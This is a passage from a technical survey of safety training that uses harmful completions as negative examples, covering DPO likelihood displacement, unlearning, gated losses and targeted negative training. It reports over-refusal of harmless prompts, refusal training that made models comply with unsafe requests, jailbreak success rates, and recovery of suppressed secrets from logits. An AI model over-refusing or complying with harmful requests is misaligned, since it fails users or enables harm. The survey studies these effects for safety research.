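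| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-type loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on 330,000 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

The instructions in the last two rows are decisive. Duan and colleagues added them to the prompts when sampling the model's own answers, and some asked for ethical behaviour. Without the instructions, D2O hardly improved on Alpaca and did worse than the version with no samples. The gradient suggests why. Raising the probability of samples from the original model pulls the trained model back towards the original, as a KL penalty would, and this works against the negative term. Samples from an instructed model pull it towards the way the model behaves when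 asked to be good. D2O therefore still depends on preferred answers, but they come from the instructed model rather than from people.

Gradient ascent barely reduced harmfulness here, although Yao and colleagues had used it to bring harmful answers close to zero. Duan and colleagues attribute the poor result to catastrophic unlearning. But a model that had collapsed would have lost much of its knowledge, and theirs scored 38.61 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before training and 38.63 after. More likely the training was too gentle to change much, whereas Yao and colleagues had deliberately continued far beyond the first signs of success. The comparison with the NPO-type loss may therefore understate how well gradient ascent works.

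D2O's lead over DPO holds across reward models trained on different data. The harmfulness and helpfulness reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but D2O also scored highest on a third reward model trained on other data, though by a small margin. All of these scores are averages, so rare harmful answers hardly affect them.

### Penalising tokens with similar meanings

None of these losses depends on what the alternatives to a harmful token mean. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (ICLR 2025), Lu, Sinha and Varakantham try to move probability away from everything that resembles the harmful token in meaning.

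They start from the earth mover's distance, the minimum cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. The cost of a move depends on the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Moving probability between tokens with similar embeddings is cheap, and moving it between dissimilar ones is expensive. Training should increase the distance between the model's predictions and the harmful token. Because the exact distance is generally expensive to compute, Lu and colleagues maximise a simpler lower bound. For a harmful token y, the loss at each position is

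L = −‖e(y) − m‖²

where e(y) is the token's embedding, scaled to length one, and m is the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. One step of gradient descent changes the logit of any token j by

2η·p_j·(m − e(y))·(e(j) − m).

The product of the two brackets is negative for tokens whose embeddings are close to y's, so the logits of a harmful word's synonyms fall along with the word's own logit.

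In the four-token example after a harmful opening, suppose harmful tokens A and B have the same embedding, and the two safe tokens share another at a right angle to it. One step against A with η = 1 lowers the total probability of harmful text from 75.0% to 69.1%, whereas gradient ascent raised it. But if all four embeddings are at right angles to each other, the same step raises the total to 81.4%. The loss prevents probability from moving to B only if B's embedding is similar to A's. This is probably true of an insult and its synonym, but may not be true of two different first steps towards the same crime.

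As with unlikelihood, the factor p_j also makes the push on a low-probability token weak. This hardly mattered in the experiments, because Lu and colleagues started from base models that readily gave harmful answers. They combined 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with up to 1,000 harmful answers. They collected the harmful answers by training the base model to follow instructions, sampling its answers to toxic prompts, and keeping those that OpenAI's moderation service flagged.

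They compared the semantic loss with a penalty of the form −log(1 − p) on the harmful answer, and with ordinary training on safe answers to the same prompts. As written, the penalty's formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which would make its gradient negligible. The penalty worked, though, so the implementation presumably averages over tokens. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 518 test prompts, first for Llama 7B and then for Llama 13B.

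| Safety examples in training | Safe answers | Likelihood penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| 500 | 27 / 9 | 13 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 300 | 50 / 16 | 12 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| 100 | 80 / 75 | 55 / 74 | 5 / 6 |

With 100 examples, the semantic loss performs far better. With 300 or more, the two negative losses perform about equally well for the larger model. Lu and colleagues attribute the advantage to each example also lowering the probability of similar words. This explanation is consistent with the gradient, but they did not test it separately, for instance by shuffling the embeddings.

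The semantic loss did not make answers to ordinary instructions worse. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the semantic-loss version of Llama 7B beat a fixed reference model in 57.4% of comparisons, compared with 56.1% for the version trained without safety examples and 54.5% for the version trained with the likelihood penalty. The 20,000 ordinary examples probably kept these models from producing the whitespace and repetition that Yao and colleagues saw.

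Some of the removed probability apparently went to refusals, although the safety data contained none. As the models became safer, they refused more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models trained on explicit refusals showed the same pattern. When Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by training on helpful answers to such prompts, the models became less safe. With a stronger penalty, the models began to answer in languages other than English.

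### Effects on unseen harmful questions

Lu and colleagues tested on different prompts from those they trained on, so suppressing some harmful answers must have lowered the probability of others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* and called it a ripple effect.

The Safe Unlearning method applies an NPO-type loss to harmful answers, alongside training on refusals and ordinary conversations. Training used only 100 harmful questions from HarmBench, a standard test set, and testing used 100 different ones. A model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers. The comparison models trained on the ordinary conversations, either alone or with the same refusals.

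| Unseen harmful questions | Conversations only | With refusals | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | | | |
| Harmful answers | 67% | 34% | 1% |
| Harmful answers after a forced harmful opening | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Perplexity of prepared harmful answers | 1.84 | 1.96 | 763,000 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | |
| Harmful answers | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Harmful answers after a forced harmful opening | 87% | 88% | 0% |
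| Perplexity of prepared harmful answers | 1.71 | 1.74 | 589,000 |

The rows with a forced opening matter most for where the probability goes. With the negative term, harmful continuations practically disappeared after a harmful opening, although squeezing could have made them more likely. Refusal training alone left them about as frequent as before. The negative term therefore acted on later parts of the answers, even for questions the model had never seen in training.

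The models also resisted most of the several kinds of attack that reworded or extended the questions. The share of harmful answers to unseen questions was mostly 5% or less, but one kind of attack succeeded on 26% of the questions with Mistral and 15% with Llama.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to the similarity among harmful answers. When they plotted the models' internal representations, answers to harmful questions formed a group separate from harmless answers, but the questions scattered when an attack altered their wording. A model that learns to recognise harmful questions can therefore miss the altered ones, but its answers to them would still resemble the negative examples used in training. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, harmful answers have a high similarity K to one another.

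Part of the similarity is literal repetition. Advice to use a false identity document occurs in answers about several crimes, and many harmful answers open by announcing a plan or a list of steps. The model learned to avoid such openings only when the question was harmful. In one example, the probability of "Here" as the first word fell from 0.23 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after a harmful question, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 after a question about business etiquette. The probability of words that training had not covered also fell. In an unseen answer about hiring a killer, the probability of "criminal" dropped from 0.51 to 0.00004.

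The plots show that harmful answers are similar but do not show that this similarity causes the ripple effect. The same unrestricted model wrote both the training negatives and the prepared test answers, so part of the rise in perplexity may reflect a shared style, the kind of similarity that Ren and Sutherland found. The shares of harmful answers do not have this problem because they come from text that the trained models generated.

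*SafeLLM* (2025), a later unlearning method that uses Safe Unlearning as a comparison, reports the same pattern in known harmful text. For questions about counterfeiting, the probability of the harmful content fell from 0.35 to 6 × 10⁻⁹.

The ripple effect was weakest for requests that a model can satisfy in many ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues contrast instructions for a pipe bomb, which involve a fairly fixed series of steps, with an article that denies the scale of a genocide. A model can generate false claims for such an article in countless ways, and training against a few leaves the others available. Probability is most likely to move to other harmful completions in this case. Subtle bias and requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's intention were also difficult.

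Safe Unlearning also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 2.8% to 7.2%. Both models kept most of their closely related harmless knowledge. On 100 questions about topics such as the legal uses of software that can also hide a crime, Llama gave useful answers to 97 and Mistral to 99.

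### Reading risky text without learning to produce it

All the methods so far correct a model that has already learned to produce harmful text. The method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earlier, while the model is still learning from large amounts of ordinary text. Developers usually filter toxic documents out of this data, but a model that has never read toxic text is worse at recognising it.

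The SLUNG method leaves toxic passages in the documents and changes only the loss on their tokens. One version sets that loss to zero (masking), and the other uses the unlikelihood loss. The toxic tokens stay in the model's context, and the model trains as usual on the harmless tokens that follow. To predict a calm reply to an insult, for example, it has to represent the insult in some useful way.

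Wang and colleagues applied this to the last four billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open model, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same documents and generated much less toxic text. The original model, which had not seen the documents, generated the least toxic text. These tests used greedy decoding, so they do not measure the probability of less likely toxic completions.

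The unlikelihood version was worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the masked version, so the penalty had spread from toxic comments to the general style of the site. Wang and colleagues had already restricted the penalty to the most clearly toxic sentences, because penalising less clearly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on the answers in TOFU and treated the fictitious authors' names as the risky tokens. After ordinary training, 34.3% of the model's answers contained a name. Masking reduced this to 4.1% and unlikelihood training to 1.5%. Fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% with masking and 22.3% with unlikelihood training, still far above the untrained model's 3.5%. Instead of names, the models mostly wrote "he" or "she", or left out the subject of the sentence.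 Masking a name does not push its probability down, but it achieved most of the reduction because the model had learned other ways to begin the same sentence.

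## Preference pairs and the rejected completion

Preference training pairs each rejected completion with a preferred one for the same prompt, which shows the model what to write instead. The standard loss for these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the two completions only with each other. The preferred completion can therefore lose probability along with the rejected one, and the lost probability then goes to other completions.

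### What the loss constrains

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward R while staying close to a reference model. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best possible model for this objective is

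π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all completions sum to one.

Let r(y) again be a completion's probability relative to the reference model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log r(y) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions, so nobody can calculate it for a real model. But in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

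L = −log σ(β log r(y⁺) − β log r(y⁻))

This reduces the compute DPO needs, since training requires neither a reward model nor sampling from the model. It also means that the loss doesn't constrain the two answers' total probability, so the loss stays the same if both become half as probable.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with one of two refusals or with a harmful answer, and a developer prefers the first refusal to the second. The table shows three possible results of training with β = 0.1.

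| | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Result 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.585 |
| Result 2 | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% | 0.585 |
| Result 3 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.585 |

In all three results, the preferred refusal is ten times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss improves by the same amount. In the third, the log-probability of the preferred refusal has fallen from −0.92 to −1.61 and that of the rejected refusal from −0.92 to −3.91, while the probability of the harmful answer has almost quadrupled.

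Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A model that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it after we multiply the probabilities of all answers in the training pairs by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over all other answers in any way. Unless the pairs cover every answer the model could give, the best solution for reinforcement learning is therefore only one of many that minimise the DPO loss.

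### The two halves of the gradient

The loss does not determine where the probability goes, so the outcome depends on how training gets there. The gradient is

∇L = −β·w·[∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)], where w = σ(β log r(y⁻) − β log r(y⁺)).

The first half of the DPO update is ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer, and the second is gradient ascent on the rejected one's loss. Both halves are multiplied by the same weight w, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.27 after training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by 22,000. Unlike the weight in NPO, w shrinks only as the gap widens, so if the preferred answer also becomes less probable, training continues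 to lower the rejected one's probability for longer.

The two halves interact differently at different positions. If two refusals both begin "I cannot provide" and then diverge, the halves cancel on the shared words, so the tokens that make both answers refusals receive no direct update. At the first token that differs, one half raises the preferred token's logit, the other lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount, and the effects on all other logits cancel. After that point, the answers have different preceding text, so the preferred answer's tokens get ordinary training and the rejected answer's tokens get plain gradient ascent, including its squeezing effect.

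If logits were free parameters, the preferred answer could never lose probability under these updates. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove this for one-token answers when training changes only the last layer. Real training changes all the layers, and preferred answers often lose probability. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

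### From No to Yes

A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden embedding, a vector that depends on the preceding text, and the token's unembedding vector. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction, sometimes by more than it raises the preferred token's.

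Suppose three answers lie on a line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding away from "Never" and towards "Yes". If it moves by one unit, the three logits change by −2, −1 and +1. If the probabilities were 30% for "Never", 60% for "No" and 10% for "Yes", they become 7.6%, 41.4% and 51.0%. The loss has improved because "No" is now more than five times as probable as "Never" instead of twice, but "Yes" is now the most probable answer.

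Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it would say that statement. After supervised training, they did ten DPO runs, each on a single different prompt, and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during each run.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
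|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |

The last row is not alarming, because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form. Catastrophic displacement occurred when the two answers in the pair had similar meanings.

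The appendix shows that the rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was temporary. "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average after five training steps, but after 25 steps the largest gain was 90 points, for a lower-case "no" with a space in front. At step 100, two spellings of "no" still accounted for most of the gain, so most of the probability that "No" had lost by the end went to other spellings of the same word. The temporary rise of "Yes" would still matter to a developer who stopped training early. In models without the round of supervised training, the shift towards an opposite meaning appeared in Gemma-2B but not in OLMo-1B.

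### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two safety-trained chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more often. They used about 370 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. Each model generated two answers per request at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, the preferred answer was the one a reward model scored higher.

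After one pass of DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Before training, Llama refused in both of its sampled answers to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of refusals, including those it was supposed to make more likely. The average log-probability of the preferred answers dropped by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Picking the preferred answer at random when both had the same label gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause.

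This result is strong evidence that a safety dataset can make a model less safe, but weak evidence against using harmful completions as negative examples, since most of the negative examples were harmless. It is also consistent with the ripple effect in the Safe Unlearning experiments, where penalising some harmful answers made others less likely. Here the penalised answers were refusals, and other refusals became less likely.

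Two further experiments bear more directly on harmful negatives. In one, Razin and colleagues replaced the models' own answers with answers that other models had written and people had labelled, so that every pair consisted of a preferred refusal and a rejected, harmful non-refusal. DPO then worked as intended, raising the probability of the preferred refusals without lowering the refusal rate.

In the other, they trained only on the original pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. The model again refused less often, although every rejected answer now complied with an unsafe request. Some increase in compliance would be unsurprising because the preferred answers complied too, but those answers also lost probability. The probability taken from the pair evidently did not go to refusals. Whether penalising a harmful answer made the model safer or less safe depended on the answer it was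 paired with.

The size of the drop partly reflects the training settings. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was fifty times the rate in their tests on ordinary preference data. They don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they note that many developers have used it successfully.

### Scoring the similarity of a pair

If similar answers cause the problem, developers could look for them before training. Razin and colleagues derived a measure for this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

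CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means greater similarity and predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The first term reflects how strongly training against the rejected answer also affects the preferred one, and the second reflects how strongly the preferred answer's own half of the gradient raises its probability. For example, if H⁺ is (3, 0), a rejected answer with H⁻ = (3, 1) scores 0, while one with H⁻ = (0, 3) scores −9.

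The derivation treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can move directly, and describes only the immediate effect of an update. It also sets a group of varying coefficients to one, although nearly a third of them are negative in practice, so the score needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the preferred answers' probability fell. This held for all three models, and preferred answers in the lowest-scoring group gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

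Length also affects the score. In the example, a rejected answer twice as long as the preferred one, with hidden embeddings pointing in the same direction, has H⁻ = (6, 0) and scores 9. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version of the score that averages each answer's hidden embeddings instead of adding them.

CHES compares the two answers in a pair, but pairs can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the preferred answer gained probability, as did an answer with a similar meaning, while the rejected answer lost probability. When they took a step on a whole dataset at once, many preferred answers lost probability. They attribute this to similarities between answers to different prompts. Their theorem is less helpful for working out where the probability goes, because it treats answers as independent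 and predicts no change in the probability of answers outside the dataset. That cannot be exactly true in general, since the gains and losses inside the dataset would have to cancel.

### Three remedies for the refusal pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the loss of refusals. The first was an anchor term, which adds the ordinary loss on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

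Several earlier variants of DPO, including regularized preference optimization (RPO), have a similar term. The second remedy used the human-labelled pairs already described, and the third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
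|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| DPO with the likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the likelihood term |

The last row shows that filtering increased refusals more than the likelihood term did, even though the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability. That probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Likelihood displacement is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, because it tracks the probability of one exact wording, and a model can refuse in many ways.

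The likelihood term has the opposite weakness. It reliably raises the probability of the chosen wording, but DPO still lowers the probability of a second refusal in most pairs. Razin and colleagues chose the value of λ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training requests (1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama), so the term was tested at its best setting.

Five percent of the training set is only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but above that the refusal rate fell again. For Llama, the filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, because these tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. The judge's labels would have identified them too. CHES should be more useful where no such labels exist, as in general preference data, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves models there.

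### Weakening the push on improbable answers

Another approach keeps all the pairs and changes the negative half of the gradient. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that pushing on a rejected answer becomes destructive once the answer is already improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β log r(y⁺) − β·g·log r(y⁻)), where g = 1/(1 + exp(−α(s − τ))).

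Here s measures how probable the rejected answer currently is, τ is the value of s at which the gate is half closed, and α determines how abruptly it closes. One version of s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The other is their tenth percentile, which detects a few very improbable tokens in an otherwise likely answer. Training treats g as a constant, so the model cannot learn to lower the loss by changing the gate.

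With its default settings, the version based on the average gives a rejected answer half the normal push when the answer's average token probability is 10%, and about 8% of the normal push when it is 5%. The push never falls below 0.7% of normal. The version based on the tenth percentile is much milder and always keeps at least 44% of the push. Both versions also make the weight w shrink more slowly, because the gap in the loss is smaller, so the part of the gradient that raises the preferred answer stays strong for longer.

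Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless conversation. The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, including results for two earlier alternatives to DPO. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO also sets a target for each answer's own log-ratio.

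| Method | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, average | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Standard DPO lowered the probability of unrelated answers even more than that of rejected ones, while the model's most probable tokens gained probability. The gate largely prevented this, but so did Cal-DPO. Ren and Sutherland proposed supervised training on both answers before DPO as a remedy, but it did not help here, and the preferred answers fell by 12.20.

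With the gate, preferred answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Standard DPO did little damage in some of these combinations, such as those with LLaMA-7B, where preferred answers fell by only 0.06 on Anthropic-HH and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. Two judge models preferred the gated versions' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts.

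Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar gate in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiplying the rejected answer's log-ratio by a weight based on its average log-probability per token. They worked with models that answer questions about images, and they tested the quality of captions and answers, not safety. Mouiche and Bahi did not test safety either, and they leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

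In safety training, the gate may protect the improbable answers that developers want to eliminate. The gate depends only on the current probability, unlike NPO's weight, so the version based on the average can be nearly closed for a rare answer from the first step.

This problem is less serious than it seems for answers that are rare only because of how they begin. Suppose a harmful answer of 100 tokens opens with a token of probability 0.1%, and every later token has a probability of 60%. Its average token probability is 56%, so the gate stays fully open. The gate closes on text that is improbable throughout. The model would almost never sample a 100-token answer with an average token probability of 5%, so lowering that probability further would have no direct benefit.

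Extreme suppression of rejected answers might still help indirectly. Safe Unlearning, which worked even after a forced harmful opening, drove the perplexity of unseen harmful answers above 500,000. Nobody has shown that it needed to go that far, but a gated loss would have stopped much earlier, since the gate based on the average is half closed when a rejected answer reaches a perplexity of 10. The gate also limited suppression in the table's results, where rejected answers became on average about 1,500 times less probable, compared with about 280 billion times under standard DPO.

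The improved figure for unrelated answers is also ambiguous. Mouiche and Bahi count it as damage when a model concentrates probability on its most likely outputs. But if the most likely output is a refusal, that concentration makes harmful answers rarer, and a method that preserves unrelated answers may preserve the harmful ones too. The gate does help when the most likely output is harmful.

In a few cases, the rejected answers became more probable. With LLaMA-7B, the tenth-percentile gate and the additional supervised training, their average log-probability rose by 2.17, which makes them almost nine times as likely. Mouiche and Bahi suggest that raising the probability of the preferred answer also tends to raise that of the rejected one, because their gradients overlap, and that the weakened push against the rejected answer no longer outweighs this. The increase may not matter when the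 rejected answer is only lower in quality, but it would defeat the purpose of the training when that answer is harmful.

### Learning from penalised text

Even training that strongly lowers a text's probability can have a side effect, because the model has to learn something about that particular text to make it improbable. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether this knowledge can later help the model produce the text. He used DPO to train Pythia-160M against 2,560 random passwords, which the model could not have known beforehand. Each password was 16 tokens long and drawn from an alphabet of 26 tokens.

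Training had three phases. In the first, the model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". In the second, DPO trained it to prefer fresh random passwords to the 2,560 listed ones, again after "regular", and each listed password appeared 60 times. In the third, the model learned to produce 95% of the listed passwords after "reverse", while the earlier training continued. The remaining 128 passwords never appeared after "reverse", so the model saw them only as rejected answers.

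A model guessing at random would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. For the 128 held-out passwords after "reverse", the average was about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than chance. The increase was consistent across eight runs (p < 0.0003). The model had apparently learned a partly general rule to produce text after "reverse" that it avoids after "regular".

The 13% applies to each token, so a whole password became roughly seven times as likely as under random guessing. An attacker would still have almost no chance of guessing it, since there are more than 10²² possible passwords. The result comes from the most favourable moment of the third phase, and the effect faded afterwards. Roger applied the same measure to new random passwords and got values slightly below chance, so picking the best moment does not explain the result.

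The effect also depended on an artificial set-up, which required the two prefixes and kept half of the network frozen during the second phase. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than 25% of the listed passwords were held out. Ordinary safety training contains nothing like the third phase, which rewards the model for producing most of the text it has just learned to avoid. Roger worries that something similar could arise by accident, for example if penalised examples contain correct code that helps the model with later tasks.

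Roger distinguishes his result from jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak usually brings out something the model could already produce before that training, whereas the passwords were new to it. The risk therefore applies mainly to negative examples containing information the model lacks, such as a leaked password, an unpublished security flaw or detailed instructions from a more capable model. Sampling the negatives from the model itself reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model can generate a real flaw by chance and then memorise it through the penalty. Someone who can read the model's logits could also recover a suppressed secret by looking for tokens with unusually low values.

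## Directing the removed probability to safe completions

A penalty on a harmful completion lowers its probability without specifying which completions should become more likely instead. The unlikelihood loss is zero once the harmful completion's probability is zero, whether that probability went to a refusal, nonsense or another harmful answer. Developers can add a target for the removed probability, either a refusal or the model's other answers in the same proportions as before.

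### The rescaled target

To keep the old proportions, we remove the harmful completions from the original distribution and rescale the rest:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x)/(1 − h) for every safe completion y, and 0 for every harmful one, where h is the old harmful probability.

If three safe completions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and a harmful one has 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 and 0. Sampling from the old model and discarding every harmful answer would give the same distribution.

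Among all distributions without harmful completions, this one is the closest to the old model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ p_old) = KL(q ‖ p_new) − log(1 − h).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p_new. In the example, the smallest possible divergence is 0.105. A model that always gave the first safe answer would be equally harmless, but its divergence would be 0.693. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) covers the more general case, including softer constraints such as having half of all outputs mention a female character.

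*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the rescaled target for mathematical proofs, with incorrect proofs in place of harmful answers. It shows that the optimum of standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches this target as the penalty's weight λ shrinks. If safe answers earn a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, the optimal model in our example answers harmfully 3.9% of the time at λ = 1 and 0.07% at λ = 0.2.

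The penalty also preserves the old proportions between completions, so a small penalty preserves them less well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the reward alone makes the model's distribution collapse. Even with a penalty, the model can stop giving some good answers, because reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which hardly penalises omissions. When Kruszewski and colleagues moved towards the opposite divergence, from the target to the model, their models solved more problems given 256 attempts but were less reliable on a single attempt.

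### Removing tokens instead of completions

Nobody can list all completions, so methods remove unwanted tokens one position at a time. The result can differ from the rescaled target. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), which concerns forcing models to follow a grammar, illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A 0 may appear only in strings that start with 0, so there are 17 valid strings, 16 that start with 0 and the string 11111. If the model gives all 32 strings equal probability, each valid one should end up with 1/17. But if the software only blocks invalid digits at each position, the first digit is still a 1 half the time, so half of all samples are 11111.

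*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule that an exact method must weight each possible next token by the probability that the model will then complete the text acceptably.

Suppose a model begins half its answers with a refusal and half by agreeing to help, and nine in ten of the agreeing answers turn harmful. Discarding the harmful completions would reduce the share of agreeing openings from 50% to 9.1%. Removing only the later harmful tokens would leave that share at 50%, and the model would be safe only if training had removed every harmful continuation.

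### Targeted Negative Training

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) introduce a four-step method, targeted negative training (TNT), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. TNT trains a model towards the rescaled distribution at each token position.

1. The original model writes an output for each training prompt.
2. An automatic detector marks the unwanted tokens in these outputs.
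3. The original model's next-token probabilities provide a target for each position. If the token at that position is marked, the target sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. If not, the target is the original distribution.
4. Training minimises the divergence between the targets and the current model, with an adjustable weight α on the marked positions.

One pass through the original model gives the probability of every possible token at each position of an output, so the method can calculate the divergence exactly. This requires keeping the original model in memory and running it at every training step.

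When TNT minimises the divergence from the target to the model, each logit changes by η times the difference between the token's target probability and its current one. The first step is therefore identical to a step of unlikelihood training.

The two methods differ from the second step on. Each unlikelihood update corresponds to a target made by rescaling the current model's probabilities, so a token that has gained too much keeps its gain. TNT computes its target from the original model's probabilities, which corrects the excess. The table shows the difference for the earlier example, assuming a single token determines which of the four completions is produced.

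| | Safe 1 | Safe 2 | Safe 3 | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Rescaled target | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Unlikelihood after many small steps | 69% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

This may explain an observation in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025). The output tended to collapse to the most frequent token when the target changed along with the model, and calculating the target from the initial model prevented the collapse.

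Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, nevertheless prefer a moving target, recomputed from the current model at each step, because they expect that model to become more and more like one that never saw the unwanted data. In the target, they set the unwanted token's probability to one divided by the vocabulary size and rescale the model's other probabilities. On a test with news articles, their method balanced forgetting against retaining knowledge better than NPO did. But if we treat the logits as free parameters and the target as fixed within each step, the updates have the same direction as gradient ascent, so a moving target does not prevent squeezing.

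### What Targeted Negative Training changed

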